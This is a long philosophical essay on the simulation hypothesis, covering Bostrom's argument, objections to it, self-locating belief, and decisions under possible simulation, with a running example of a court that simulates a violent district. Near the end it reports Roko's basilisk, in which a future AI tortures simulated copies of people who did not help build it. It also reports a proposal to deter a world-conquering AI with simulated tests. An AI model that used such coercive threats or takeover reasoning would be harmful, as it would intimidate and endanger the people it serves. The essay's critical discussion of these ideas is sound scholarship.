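Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) say in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* that no direct observation yet counts for or against the hypothesis. They report the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's objection that attempts to reproduce the laws of nature with an algorithm usually conflict with the symmetries of Einstein's theories of relativity, and that physicists have looked for signs of step-by-step laws without finding any. Her objection is a reason to doubt that a simple program is computing our physics from the bottom up. It counts less against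 simulators who only make our experiments come out right, but Hossenfelder also asks how a program could detect who is looking at what and fill in the details without ever producing an inconsistency. Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone's beliefs doesn't really explain how a program could do this.

Neukart and colleagues propose building simulated universes, letting those universes produce further simulations, and studying how the whole chain behaves. We might learn a lot this way about simulations that run under our laws of physics, but our own simulators, if we have any, could have different laws.

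None of these experiments could help someone in a faithful simulation of the past tell that it was a simulation. If the original physicists found no pattern in the cosmic rays, the simulated physicists must find none either, even if the court's computer does use a grid. The court could take the readings from the original physicists' published papers. The philosopher Preston Greene has warned that looking for evidence could be dangerous, because simulators might shut down a world whose inhabitants had discovered they were simulated. A court reproducing the past would have less reason to do that, since it would expect the simulated physicists to run the same experiments as the originals.

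### Whether undecidability rules out a simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that we don't need an experiment, because a simulated universe is impossible. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it can express arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. They assume that a computable theory of all physics would be such a system. A theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that the theory also couldn't define truth for its own statements, and one of Gregory Chaitin's implies that it couldn't settle statements above a certain complexity.

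They add examples from physics, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They conclude that a complete theory needs something beyond computation to certify truths that no algorithm can establish. They call this an external truth predicate and hold that it is part of nature. A simulation runs on an algorithm and would have to leave it out, so they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

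Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a process without proving every truth about it. His example is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. The next step is easy to work out from these rules, but no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that getting from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. Nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

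Redden's reply is convincing. The court's computer has to calculate what each neuron does next, and it can do that without determining whether the district will ever be at peace. The truth predicate doesn't fix the argument, because Faizal and colleagues never show that nature contains one.

We might be simulated even if physics turned out to be uncomputable. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, saw no reason why a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own couldn't simulate ours. He suggested that a simulator there might be able to solve even the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in general.

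### How much of what we believe would be false

Chalmers concludes that we can't know that we are not in a simulation. Unlike many people, he doesn't think this means we can't know whether we have hands. He argues that if we are in a perfect simulation, most of our beliefs are still true. Tables and hands would exist, and they would be made of bits.

Chalmers compares this to earlier scientific discoveries. Apples are still red, even though science showed that their surfaces lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have. The basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall, even though relativity showed that space is not the fixed container, the same for everyone, that it seems to be. On Chalmers's view, words like "red" and "tall" refer to whatever plays a certain role in our world, and in a simulation, digital processes play that role. If so, the simulated midwife sees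 a real hand too, and externalists can no longer use the hand to tell the two women apart.

Christopher Peacocke objects that something can play the role of space without being space. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds that affect one another only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then works rather like distance, but it isn't a third dimension of space. Chalmers asks us to suppose that pitch also causes all our experiences of location along the third dimension, and always has. He thinks that if we discovered this, we would say we had learned what the third dimension is made of. That seems a natural thing to say, though Terry Horgan, another critic, insists that people in a simulation would be systematically wrong about the world around them.

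Even if Chalmers is right about perfect simulations, the midwife is in a much smaller one. The court's simulation covers one district and began less than a year ago. She remembers growing up there, but nobody in her world saw her when she was a child. She thinks she has a brother in the capital, but the court has not simulated the capital.

Chalmers and Schwitzgebel disagree about how likely small simulations are. Schwitzgebel imagines a simulated city with nothing beyond its limits. People who leave it cease to exist, then reappear with false memories of a trip. Chalmers asks where the memories would come from. If a New Yorker remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, the simulation probably had to include Schwitzgebel in nearly full detail to produce his side of the call, and then his friends and colleagues too. A simulation of a modern city would therefore tend to grow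 until it covered most of the Earth. Chalmers allows that an isolated population in the past might be easier to simulate separately.

He also points out that even if simulations of one person were a million times as common as simulations of a billion people, the large ones would still hold a thousand times as many people in total. He tentatively concludes that if we are simulated, we are probably in a large simulation, but he puts the chance that we are in a small one at no less than one in ten.

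Grace Helton raises a more disturbing possibility, that the other people in a simulation might have no minds. Ethical simulators might even prefer this, because unconscious figures can't suffer. Chalmers gives a similar answer based on numbers, that most conscious people would still be in simulations containing many conscious people. But he agrees that it would be very bad to live among people who felt nothing. His argument that simulated tables are real also doesn't show that simulated people are conscious, so an official in a simulation could be wrong to believe that his wife loved him.

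## How likely it is that we are simulated ourselves

Even if the midwife cannot tell from anything she observes whether she is the original, she can ask how many people are in her position and what share of them are simulated. Bostrom asks the same about us in his simulation argument.

### Bostrom's fraction

Suppose many civilisations like ours exist over the history of the universe, and on average H people live in each one before it could run ancestor simulations. A share p of the civilisations eventually gain that power. Those that do run N ancestor simulations each, on average, with H people in every simulation. For each civilisation there are then H original people and, on average, pNH simulated ones, so the simulated fraction is:

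f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred gains the power to run simulations, and each of those runs 1,000 of them, then pN is 10 and f is 10/11, or about 0.91.

In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom divides N into two parts: the share of powerful civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and the number that each interested civilisation runs. He expects the second number to be enormous because the computation would be so cheap for them. If it is a billion, f stays below one half only if fewer than one civilisation in a billion both gains the power and uses it this way. He concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

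1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to gain the power.
2. Almost none of those that gain it are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom's argument concludes that at least one of the three claims is true, not that the third is. He suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among them. He later put the chance that we are simulated at about 20 percent, according to *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022).

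The formula can go wrong because it uses averages. Carlsmith imagines two civilisations. One has ten people and later runs 1,000 simulations of ten people each, while the other has a billion people and never runs any. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but the true fraction is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author pointed out this problem themselves in 2011 and suggested repairs. The problem matters only if the civilisations that run simulations have much smaller early populations than those that don't.

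Bostrom needs the indifference principle to get from the third claim to the conclusion that *we* are almost certainly simulated. If a fraction x of people like you are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, you should assign probability x to being simulated. He applies the same reasoning to a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60 percent of people carry it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 60 percent confident that you carry it, even though carriers and non-carriers lead different lives.

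### What simulations made for judging add

The court's 1,000 runs contain a million simulated people, about one for every 100,000 humans who have ever lived. If nobody ran other simulations, f for humanity as a whole would be about 0.00001. But the real district had only 1,000 inhabitants, so among people who seem to live there in that year, simulated people outnumber the originals by 1,000 to 1. If the midwife knew about the court's plans, she should be about 99.9 percent confident that she was simulated.

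The two figures apply to people with different information. The midwife knows where she lives, and since the court simulates only her district, her location is evidence about whether she is simulated. A woman in a city that the court never simulates can ignore its runs. The figure of 0.00001 would apply only to someone who had forgotten where and when she lived.

It wouldn't help the midwife to narrow the group further, to people who ate porridge this morning and then delivered twins, even if nobody else in any run did exactly that. Carlsmith uses an example to explain why. Suppose you wake in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A truthful sign says that nine of the ten people in such rooms are simulated, and that each person received a different number drawn from a hat. You are the only person with a 3, but each simulated person was as likely to draw it as the one who isn't simulated,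 so you should still be 90 percent confident that you are simulated. As before, a detail is evidence only if it is more common in one group than in the other.

A person's role in the case could be such a detail. In the method described earlier that needs less computation, the court computes the official in all 1,000 runs but computes the villagers in only one and replays them in the rest. If replayed villagers feel nothing, the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1 for the official but even for a villager such as the midwife. Being a suspect in an unsolved crime would then be evidence of being simulated.

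Trials like this would affect the figure for humanity in general only if there were very many of them, since it would take 100,000 of this size to produce as many simulated people as there have been humans. But a civilisation that simulated all of history 1,000 times to judge everyone who ever lived would have an N of 1,000. If one civilisation in a hundred did this, f would again be about 0.91.

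### Counting days instead of lives

The court's runs cover only one year, so the villagers' odds of being simulated depend on which year it is. During that year the odds are 1,000 to 1, and in every other year they are zero. No one in the district should instead use the ratio of simulated years to years the original villagers lived. If the original villagers lived 50 years on average, they had 50,000 years of life among them, against a million simulated years, which is a ratio of 20 to 1.

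Dainton therefore counts days of experience instead of lives. The six billion people alive in 2002 had a total of about 2 × 10¹² days of experience that year. He imagines that each person in the future spends one day in a lifelike hallucination of 2002. If ten thousand generations of ten billion people do this, they produce 10¹⁴ such days, about fifty for every real one. In this example, someone who seems to be living in 2002 should be about 98 percent confident that their current day is simulated, even though nobody spends more than one day in a simulation.

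If runs are short, a person's chance of being simulated can change from one day to the next. Suppose the midwife knows that the court will start every run on the morning of the massacre, a Wednesday. On Tuesday she can be sure that she is the original, but on Wednesday she should be almost sure that she is simulated, even though she remembers Tuesday and nothing seemed to happen to her overnight. If she is simulated, the court gave her that memory as part of the run's starting point.

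### Whether the share of simulated people should guide us

Weatherson argues that nobody has stated the indifference principle in a form that is both plausible and strong enough for Bostrom's purpose. The principle can't apply to every property that people are unsure whether they have. To show this, he invents a perfectly rational woman called Rat and a strange property.

Suppose Rat knows that 90 percent of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is confident that almost nobody else has ever had such an experience. Weatherson calls someone a *suman* if they are human and have had this experience, or simulated and have not. Since hardly anyone has had it, about 90 percent of people are sumans. If Rat applies the principle to both properties, she is 90 percent confident that she is simulated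 and about 90 percent confident that she is a suman, so she must be at least about 80 percent confident that she is both. But she knows she is not both, because a simulated suman has never had the experience and she has.

The obvious reply is that Rat's sore toe is evidence about whether she is a suman but not about whether she is simulated. Weatherson asks how we know that it isn't evidence about whether she is simulated. We may have no reason to think the experience is more likely for a human than for a simulated person, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is equally likely for both.

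This is a fair criticism, but it would not help a midwife who knew about the court. She has a positive reason to think her experiences are equally likely whether she is simulated or original, because the court built its simulation to reproduce the district. We don't know what our simulators would want, if we have any. If they mostly simulated famous or violent lives, an uneventful life would be evidence of being an original.

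But even strong evidence of that kind might not make it likely that we are originals. Carlsmith supposes that simulated people outnumber originals by a billion to one, and that an original is a million times more likely than a simulated person to have a dull life. The odds that someone with a dull life is simulated would still be 1,000 to 1.

### Relying on evidence that the conclusion undermines

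Bostrom uses physics and neuroscience to show that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of simulations. But if we are simulated, we have never observed the world that contains the computer, and its physics may be quite different from ours.

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, turns this worry into three claims that can't all be true:

1. We have good evidence about the physical limits of computers.
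2. We have no good evidence about whether we are simulated, so we lack good evidence that our hands are real, unsimulated ones.
3. Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computers.

Without the first claim, Bostrom has no reason to expect so many simulations. Without the second, the indifference principle doesn't apply, because we have evidence that we are not simulated. That leaves the third, and it would be odd to trust calculations about planet-sized computers while doubting that our own hands are real.

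Bostrom's defenders could say that either we are simulated, or our evidence about computers is sound and one of the three alternatives follows. Birch replies by changing the DNA example. Someone tells you that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you are a carrier, the real share could be anything, so the figure you heard gives you no reason to be at least 60 percent confident that you are one. Similarly, our estimates of how many simulations there will be are reliable only if we are not in one.

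If we are simulated, the simulators' computers only have to run the computers we have built. We have calculated what a planetary computer could do, but we have not built one, and the simulators would not need one to let us do that calculation.

Carlsmith avoids most of these problems with an argument that makes no claims about computers. He argues that you can't be confident both that almost everyone like you is simulated and that you are an exception. If you give a 20 percent probability to a world in which simulated people like you outnumber the originals by 999,999 to 1, you can give a probability of at most one in five million to living in that world as an original.

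Carlsmith supports this with the case of a scientist in front of a button. Pressing it will create a billion simulated people with exactly her experiences, each facing what looks like the same button, unless she is simulated herself, in which case it will do nothing. She intends to press it. Carlsmith says that in her place he would be uncomfortable assuming that he was the original, and that he would feel much the same if the copies saw slightly different specks of light. If someone accepts that the specks make little difference, it is hard to see why larger differences should matter when they are no evidence of whether a person is simulated, such as which books are on a shelf.

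The scientist could avoid the conclusion by becoming certain that the button is broken. Likewise, someone who thought it 20 percent likely that most people like us are simulated could lower that figure to almost zero. Carlsmith finds this dogmatic, because the only reason would be to avoid an unwelcome result. But he doesn't claim to know which probabilities we should end up with.

Carlsmith's argument may also apply to people who seem to have evidence that they aren't simulated. He imagines a trusted government announcing that it will simulate a billion civilisations of squid people and no humans. You can see that you aren't a squid, but you could still be simulated, because some other species could have simulated humans who hear a false announcement about squids. Carlsmith sees no reason to think this less likely in advance. If he is right, the woman in the city can't be sure that she is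 an original just because she has read that the court simulated only one district.

*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) objects that similar reasoning supports a conflicting conclusion, that each of us is a *freak observer*, formed in a random fluctuation instead of being born and growing up. Some physical theories seem to imply that a large enough universe contains vast numbers of brains like this, with false memories. Carlsmith thinks the two arguments probably succeed or fail together in some respects. If we can't take the freak observers seriously, he says, either both arguments contain some hidden confusion or we must revise more of our beliefs.

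### Not knowing whether anyone will run simulations

In Bostrom's formula, p is the share of civilisations that actually gain the power. We don't know that share, and we may never observe another civilisation. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, includes this uncertainty in the calculation. He considers two hypotheses and gives each a probability of one half. On the first, nobody ever simulates conscious people, so we are certainly originals. On the second, there is one original world and N simulated ones, so our chance of being in the original is 1/(N + 1). Together these give:

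P(original) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/(N + 1) = ½ + 1/[2(N + 1)]

With 1,000 simulated worlds, the chance that we are simulated is about 49.95 percent. It stays below one half however large that number becomes, because the hypothesis that nobody is simulated has a probability of one half.

Kipping is right that large numbers can't produce certainty if there may be no simulations at all. But his figure of one half comes almost entirely from his starting assumption that his two hypotheses are equally likely. His first hypothesis combines Bostrom's first two alternatives. If he had kept them separate and given each of the three alternatives a probability of one third, the chance that we are simulated would have been just under one third. He acknowledges that even odds may be too high for the simulation hypothesis, because it is the more complicated of his two hypotheses.

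The difference between a share and a probability matters to the midwife too. If there are a hundred similar districts and a court will simulate one of them 1,000 times, about 91 percent of all the people concerned are simulated. If instead there is only one district, and the midwife thinks it 1 percent likely that a court will ever simulate it, the chance that she is simulated is a little under 1 percent on Kipping's approach.

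Thomas has an argument that would raise this to 91 percent. Suppose the midwife thinks that, if she is the original, a future court is 1 percent likely. She then gives a weight of 99 to being the original with no future court, and a weight of 1 to being the original with one. If there is a court, she has 1,000 simulated counterparts, so by the indifference principle being simulated must get a weight of 1,000. That is 91 percent of the total weight of 1,100. Thomas applies the same reasoning to us and concludes that we are almost certainly simulated, since our descendants might create an enormous number of people like us.

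Carlsmith imagines a world in which simulation looks practically impossible, everyone considers it an outrage, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. Forecasters still see a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion simulations. Thomas's reasoning implies that the inhabitants of this world should be almost certain that they are simulated.

Carlsmith accepts the arithmetic but not the forecast. The forecasters assumed that they were originals, and someone who accepts the simulation argument already has to change some of their figures. The midwife can likewise keep her overall probability of a court at 1 percent, as in Kipping's approach. But she must then think that, if she is the original, a future court is far less likely, at about one in 100,000. It is odd that she could infer so much about what courts will do centuries later from the assumption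 that she is the original, but the alternative is to conclude from an unlikely prediction about the future that she is simulated.

Bostrom and Kipping agree that we would learn a great deal if we began running such simulations ourselves, because that would refute the hypothesis that nobody ever does. On Kipping's figures, the chance that we are simulated would rise from just under one half to nearly one. The court's judges would be in a similar position once they had created a million conscious people, although simulations of one old district are weaker evidence that somebody is simulating people like the judges.

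### Why anyone would run so many

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, does not take seriously the possibility that we are simulated. He reports that Chalmers gives it a probability of about 25 percent. The simulation argument is supposed to show that our own picture of the world gives us reason to doubt our situation, so Godfrey-Smith thinks that picture should also explain why anyone would create so many simulated people. If defenders answer that we can't know what the simulators would want, he thinks the argument becomes much weaker.

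He considers several motives for simulating people. Researchers might do it, but he asks why they would simulate a whole world instead of a small place for a short time. As entertainment, a world with this much suffering would be rather sadistic. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulation and use their bodies to generate electricity, which makes no sense because the machines have to feed them. He also doubts that software could have experiences like ours. If simulators need something closer to living brains, simulated people would take a lot of resources to create, so there would probably be fewer of them.

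Bostrom allows that advanced civilisations might lose interest in simulating their ancestors. They might have nothing left to learn from it, and might get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly. But simulations would be rare for this reason only if almost all such civilisations lost interest, including every wealthy individual in them who could act alone.

A court has a clear motive for running many simulations, since it doesn't know which starting point is right. But it simulates only one district for one year, as Godfrey-Smith would expect a researcher to do. Judging therefore explains why somebody might create a thousand copies of one village, but not why anyone would simulate eight billion people, unless they meant to judge them all.

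### Whether decent civilisations would refuse

Civilisations might also refuse to run such simulations for moral reasons. If the court wrongs its simulated villagers in the ways described earlier, a decent civilisation with the same power might ban them. Bostrom's second alternative would then be true because advanced civilisations are good.

Bostrom doubts that they would all agree, since most of us think it's good that the human race exists. He adds that agreement wouldn't be enough, because each civilisation would also have to stop the members who disagreed. Under the formula, a few exceptions could matter a lot. An average of 1,000 simulations per powerful civilisation could mean that each runs 1,000, or that 999 out of 1,000 refuse and the last one runs a million. Either way, if one civilisation in a hundred gains the power, f is about 0.91.

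Facal (2024) argues in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* that we are probably not simulated, because good simulators wouldn't have made a world with as much suffering as ours. Simulators would know almost everything that happened in their simulation and could change almost anything in it, so they could have prevented the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people. Facal thinks they would probably have wanted to, because only a cooperative species could build a machine capable of such a simulation, and cooperative species come to care about more and more beings over time. As evidence of this growing concern, he cites the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, and the long decline in violence.

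How much this lowers the probability depends on what good civilisations do instead. Suppose the odds that we are simulated are 10 to 1 before we consider suffering, and good civilisations run 99 percent of all simulations but keep them free of disease and disaster. Only one simulated person in a hundred would then see a world like ours, and the odds would fall to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. But if good civilisations run no simulations at all, someone less scrupulous runs every simulation. We should then expect to see suffering in a simulation, and the good civilisations' refusal lowers the probability that we are simulated only by reducing the number of simulations.

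Facal argues that a malevolent individual could not have created our world alone, because nobody acting alone would have the resources to simulate a whole universe. But Bostrom's simulators need to simulate only the people and whatever those people notice, which a single planetary computer could easily do. In a civilisation with many such computers, a few people who ignored the ban could create more simulated people than there have ever been original people.

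The simulators might not be cruel either. Facal imagines that our suffering might produce some great benefit in their world. He replies that they could have used figures without feelings, and that it is simpler to suppose that we are not simulated. The first reply is weaker if the simulators are a court. If Neal is right about prediction, the judges can't be nearly certain about a difficult choice without running the person who makes it. They might hate cruelty and still believe that they owe the 200 victims an answer. Suffering is good evidence against simulators who create worlds to benefit the people inside them, but simulators who want to know what happened in a terrible year have to include the suffering.

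## How to act if you may be the simulated copy

A person who might be simulated should let that possibility affect her decision only if her choice would have different effects in a simulation. This is the case in Newcomb's problem if the Predictor decides what to put in the opaque box by simulating the chooser's thoughts, because the simulated chooser's decision then determines what the original will find in the box.

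### Choosing for the original's sake

Philosophers have two main theories about such choices. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the option that has the best expected results, given that you choose it. According to *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your choice would cause. Neal illustrates the difference with an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a way of thinking that leads people to smoke. Deciding to smoke would be a sign of cancer but wouldn't cause it. That seems to be a reason not to smoke on the evidential theory, but not on the causal one.

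In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a sign that the million is there, but it can't put the million there. The evidential theory therefore favours one box and the causal theory favours both. Neal accepts the causal theory, but he argues that it also favours one box if the chooser knows that the Predictor has simulated her. She can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half. Neal assumes that she wants the original to get the money in either case. These are the original's payoffs:

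| The chooser is | The other one takes | Payoff if she takes one box | Payoff if she takes both | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| the original | both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| the copy | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| the copy | both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If she is the original, the opaque box is already full or empty, and leaving the other box behind costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, the Predictor hasn't filled the box yet and will put the million in it only if she takes one box. The expected causal gain from taking one box is:

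½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The Predictor's accuracy, R, doesn't affect this figure, because the gain is the same whatever the other chooser does. On the evidential theory, the gain is $999,000 × R, or about $998,900 if the Predictor is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. This is roughly twice the earlier figure because her choice is also evidence of what the other chooser will do, so she counts the benefits of both their choices.

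On the causal theory, taking one box is better whenever the probability that she is the copy is above 1 in 1,001, so she doesn't have to be very confident that she is. Suppose she gives functionalism only a 1 percent chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, the simulation feels nothing and she must be the original. Her probability of being the copy is then about half a percent, and taking one box still has an expected gain of about $4,000 over taking both.

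Neal sets aside the worry that there may be no original and no money, although he admits it would be a major concern in reality. This worry shouldn't change her decision, because if nobody will receive the money, neither choice does any good.

The calculation changes if the Predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If all three copies are certain to take one box, none can change the result alone, so each might as well act as if she were the original and take both. But if they all reason like this, the original loses the million. Neal finds that each chooser should decide at random, taking both boxes about one time in 6,000. This earns the original only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but it shows that the choosers shouldn't think of themselves as a single person who must always make the same choice.

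A simulated official has even less influence over the court's verdict. If one of the 630 who gave the order had refused, the court's figure would have fallen from 63 percent to 62.9 percent.

### A copy who doesn't care

The simulated chooser will never spend the money, and the Predictor will probably switch her off soon after she decides. For a chooser who cares only about what happens to her, the choice makes no difference if she is the copy, so she should choose as if she were the original. The two theories then disagree again, and on the causal theory she should take both boxes.

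Neal doubts that anyone could be so indifferent. The copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's, and she is never sure she isn't the original. He also argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about people who closely resemble her would have no reason to care about her own future self.

But a selfish person could answer that, if she is the copy, the original will not continue her life as her future self would, because the original won't remember anything the copy thought after the Predictor's examination. Caring about this seems coherent, if unattractive. Even so, taking one box is still better on the causal theory if, as the copy, she would value a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

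### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a case in which even a completely selfish person has to consider that he might be the copy. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

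Before the message came, Dr. Evil could have told himself that he didn't care what happened to duplicates, but now he can't be sure that he isn't one. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Elga relies on an indifference principle that applies only to people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable. He doesn't think you should give equal probability to living an ordinary life and to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. To defend the principle, he imagines researchers who duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still be 10 percent confident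 that it landed heads. From this he derives that, if both men had woken, each should have been 50 percent confident that he was Al.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. Suppose each man would be 90 percent confident that he was Al if both woke. In the coma case, the probability that the coin landed heads and he is Al is then proportional to 0.1 × 0.9, and the probability that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so whoever wakes should be 50 percent confident that the coin landed heads. His confidence in heads stays at 10 percent only if he assumed from the start that he was equally likely to be either man. Azhar and colleagues still find that assumption reasonable and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

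Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, makes a deeper objection based on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same precise probability, but nobody has good reason to put a precise probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks whether you are the duplicate is more like the nuclear attack. Dr. Evil could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8 or even from 0 to 1, instead of exactly one half.

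On this view, waking up in the coma case can make a precise probability vague. In Weatherson's analogy, a man rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to bet on. His neighbour, who knows nothing about the horses, gives each number a probability of one sixth. Then she hears him celebrating and learns that the die picked the winner. Her probability for each number is now as vague as her probability that the matching horse won.

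Weatherson's objection is a good one, but Dr. Evil may still need to surrender. If his range of probabilities that he is the copy starts at 0.2, he faces at least a 20 percent risk of torture by refusing, which is probably enough reason to surrender. Neal's chooser should similarly take one box if every probability in her range is above 1 in 1,001. If the range starts at zero, Weatherson's approach gives neither of them clear guidance.

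Elga is also uneasy that, if his conclusion is right, the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Suppose Dr. Evil has prepared for the message by installing 500 brains in vats, each with the same experiences as his and each due to be tortured if it surrenders. When the message arrives, he could be the real Dr. Evil, the Force's duplicate or any of the 500 brains. If he surrenders, his chance of being tortured is 500 in 502, and if he refuses, it is only 1 in 502. But the Force could respond by creating thousands of brains that it will torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could then create millions.

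### Behaving well for the simulators

Dr. Evil knows what the Force wants because it sent him a message. Bostrom imagined simulators who might reward or punish people on moral grounds but would send no message. Everyone who might be simulated would still have a selfish reason to behave well, including the simulators, who can't be sure that nobody is simulating them. Bostrom thought the effect might reinforce itself, because if simulators have a reason to be moral, the people they simulate have more reason to expect moral judgement.

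The economist Robin Hanson had already given much less uplifting advice in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). Judging from what people simulate now, he thought the vast majority of our descendants' historical simulations might be for entertainment. He argued that if you might be in one, you should, all else equal, care less about other people, live more for today, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around you happy, since one of them might be a visitor from the simulators' world.

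In his main example, someone in the future wants to attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation lasts one night and contains only the building and whatever the guests can see from it. If the visitor gets bored and leaves, the computer may erase everyone at the party and create people for the street outside. A simulated guest who wants to live as long as possible should therefore make sure everyone has a good time. She has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation will end before she retires and doesn't include Ethiopia.

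Hanson claims only that we should give some weight, perhaps a small one, to the possibility that we are at such a party. Suppose a woman thinks it 20 percent likely that she is simulated, and that half of all such simulations end before the people in them retire. Saving for retirement is then worth about 10 percent less to her than if she were sure she wasn't simulated, so she should probably keep saving. Hanson also notes that if every simulation faithfully reproduced all of history, his advice would matter only to people who want to influence "real" history or to have "real" people think well of them.

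His advice to care less about others could be more dangerous in the court's district. An official who knew about the 1,000 runs might give the order because he was almost sure his villagers were simulated. But if simulated people are conscious, the 200 deaths are just as bad in a simulation. If simulated people are not conscious but he is, he must be the original, and the villagers are real.

His excuse works only if the court has simulated him with a working brain and everyone else as unconscious figures. Even if it did this in all 1,000 runs, he would still have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original and killing 200 real people.

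Hanson also considers descendants who like to play "a moral God". He says we would do well to live in ways they would praise, but we would have to work out what people willing to play God consider moral. He jokes that they could not consistently put much emphasis on humility.

### Two proposals about powerful AI

In 2010 a user called Roko on Less Wrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, imagined a much harsher judge. It was an enormously powerful, well-intentioned future AI that wanted people to have created it as soon as possible. It might punish those who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the threat as copying such a person and torturing the copy. Roko was arguing against building such an AI, although many people later took the argument as support for building one.

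Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains how such a threat could supposedly influence people before the AI existed. Suppose Alice knows exactly how a future program called Bob will work, and sees that Bob will reward her if she leaves him money and hurt her if she doesn't. She has a reason to pay even though Bob doesn't exist yet. People called the argument a *basilisk*, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the threat would supposedly apply only to those who had thought about it. Most users rejected the argument from the start, but Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for several years, which drew far more attention to it.

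*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an online post from April 2025, suggests that people should one day simulate powerful beings who believe they rule their universe, then watch how they treat the weak. Its author worries about a future AI that takes over the world and has no use for human beings. Rulers who showed mercy would receive resources in the simulators' world, while cruel ones would receive less but would not be harshly punished. To reduce the suffering, actors would replace anyone a ruler decided to torture.

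An AI that had taken over our world could then never be sure that it wasn't in such a test. An ordinary simulation might not create this doubt, because the AI could calculate that beings like humans always lose to beings like itself and so are never in a position to test anyone. The simulators would therefore edit their subjects' understanding of logic and mathematics, so that even this calculation could be part of the test. The author accepts that this would be very weak evidence, but hopes it would persuade the AI to leave humans 0.0000001 percent of the universe, which might be enough for trillions of utopias.

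### Judges with unknown standards

All these proposals depend on knowing what the judge wants. When Hanson shared his essay on a mailing list in 2001, Hal Finney objected that such speculations depend on the simulators' "desires and motivations". Mark Walker added that if the experimenters want to study people who are unaware of the simulation, we should act as if we were not in one. Hanson quotes the two messages in separate replies.

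*Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* calls Roko's idea a kind of "transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and the unknown judge is an old problem for that wager too. Pascal argued that it is wise to bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, but a different god might punish people for making that bet. Suppose p is the probability of a judge who will reward you for some action with a benefit B, and q is the probability of one who will punish you for it with a harm H. The action's expected value from judgement is:

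pB − qH

If a judge who rewards an act is as likely as one who punishes it, and the benefit is as large as the harm, the expected gain from the act is zero. Someone who gives all her money to Roko's AI might be judged by a rival AI that punishes its competitor's supporters. Someone who tries to be entertaining, as Hanson suggests, might be simulated by historians who delete people for showing off.

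A commenter on the karma-tests post asks how the AI could know that its judges care about humans and not about octopuses. The judges might be crystal people who don't want anyone to break rocks. The author replies that the AI could be kind to every weaker creature, because the roughly 10²² stars within reach leave plenty of room. The commenter answers that the room soon runs out if the AI also has to consider things that aren't clearly agents, or creatures that don't exist yet.

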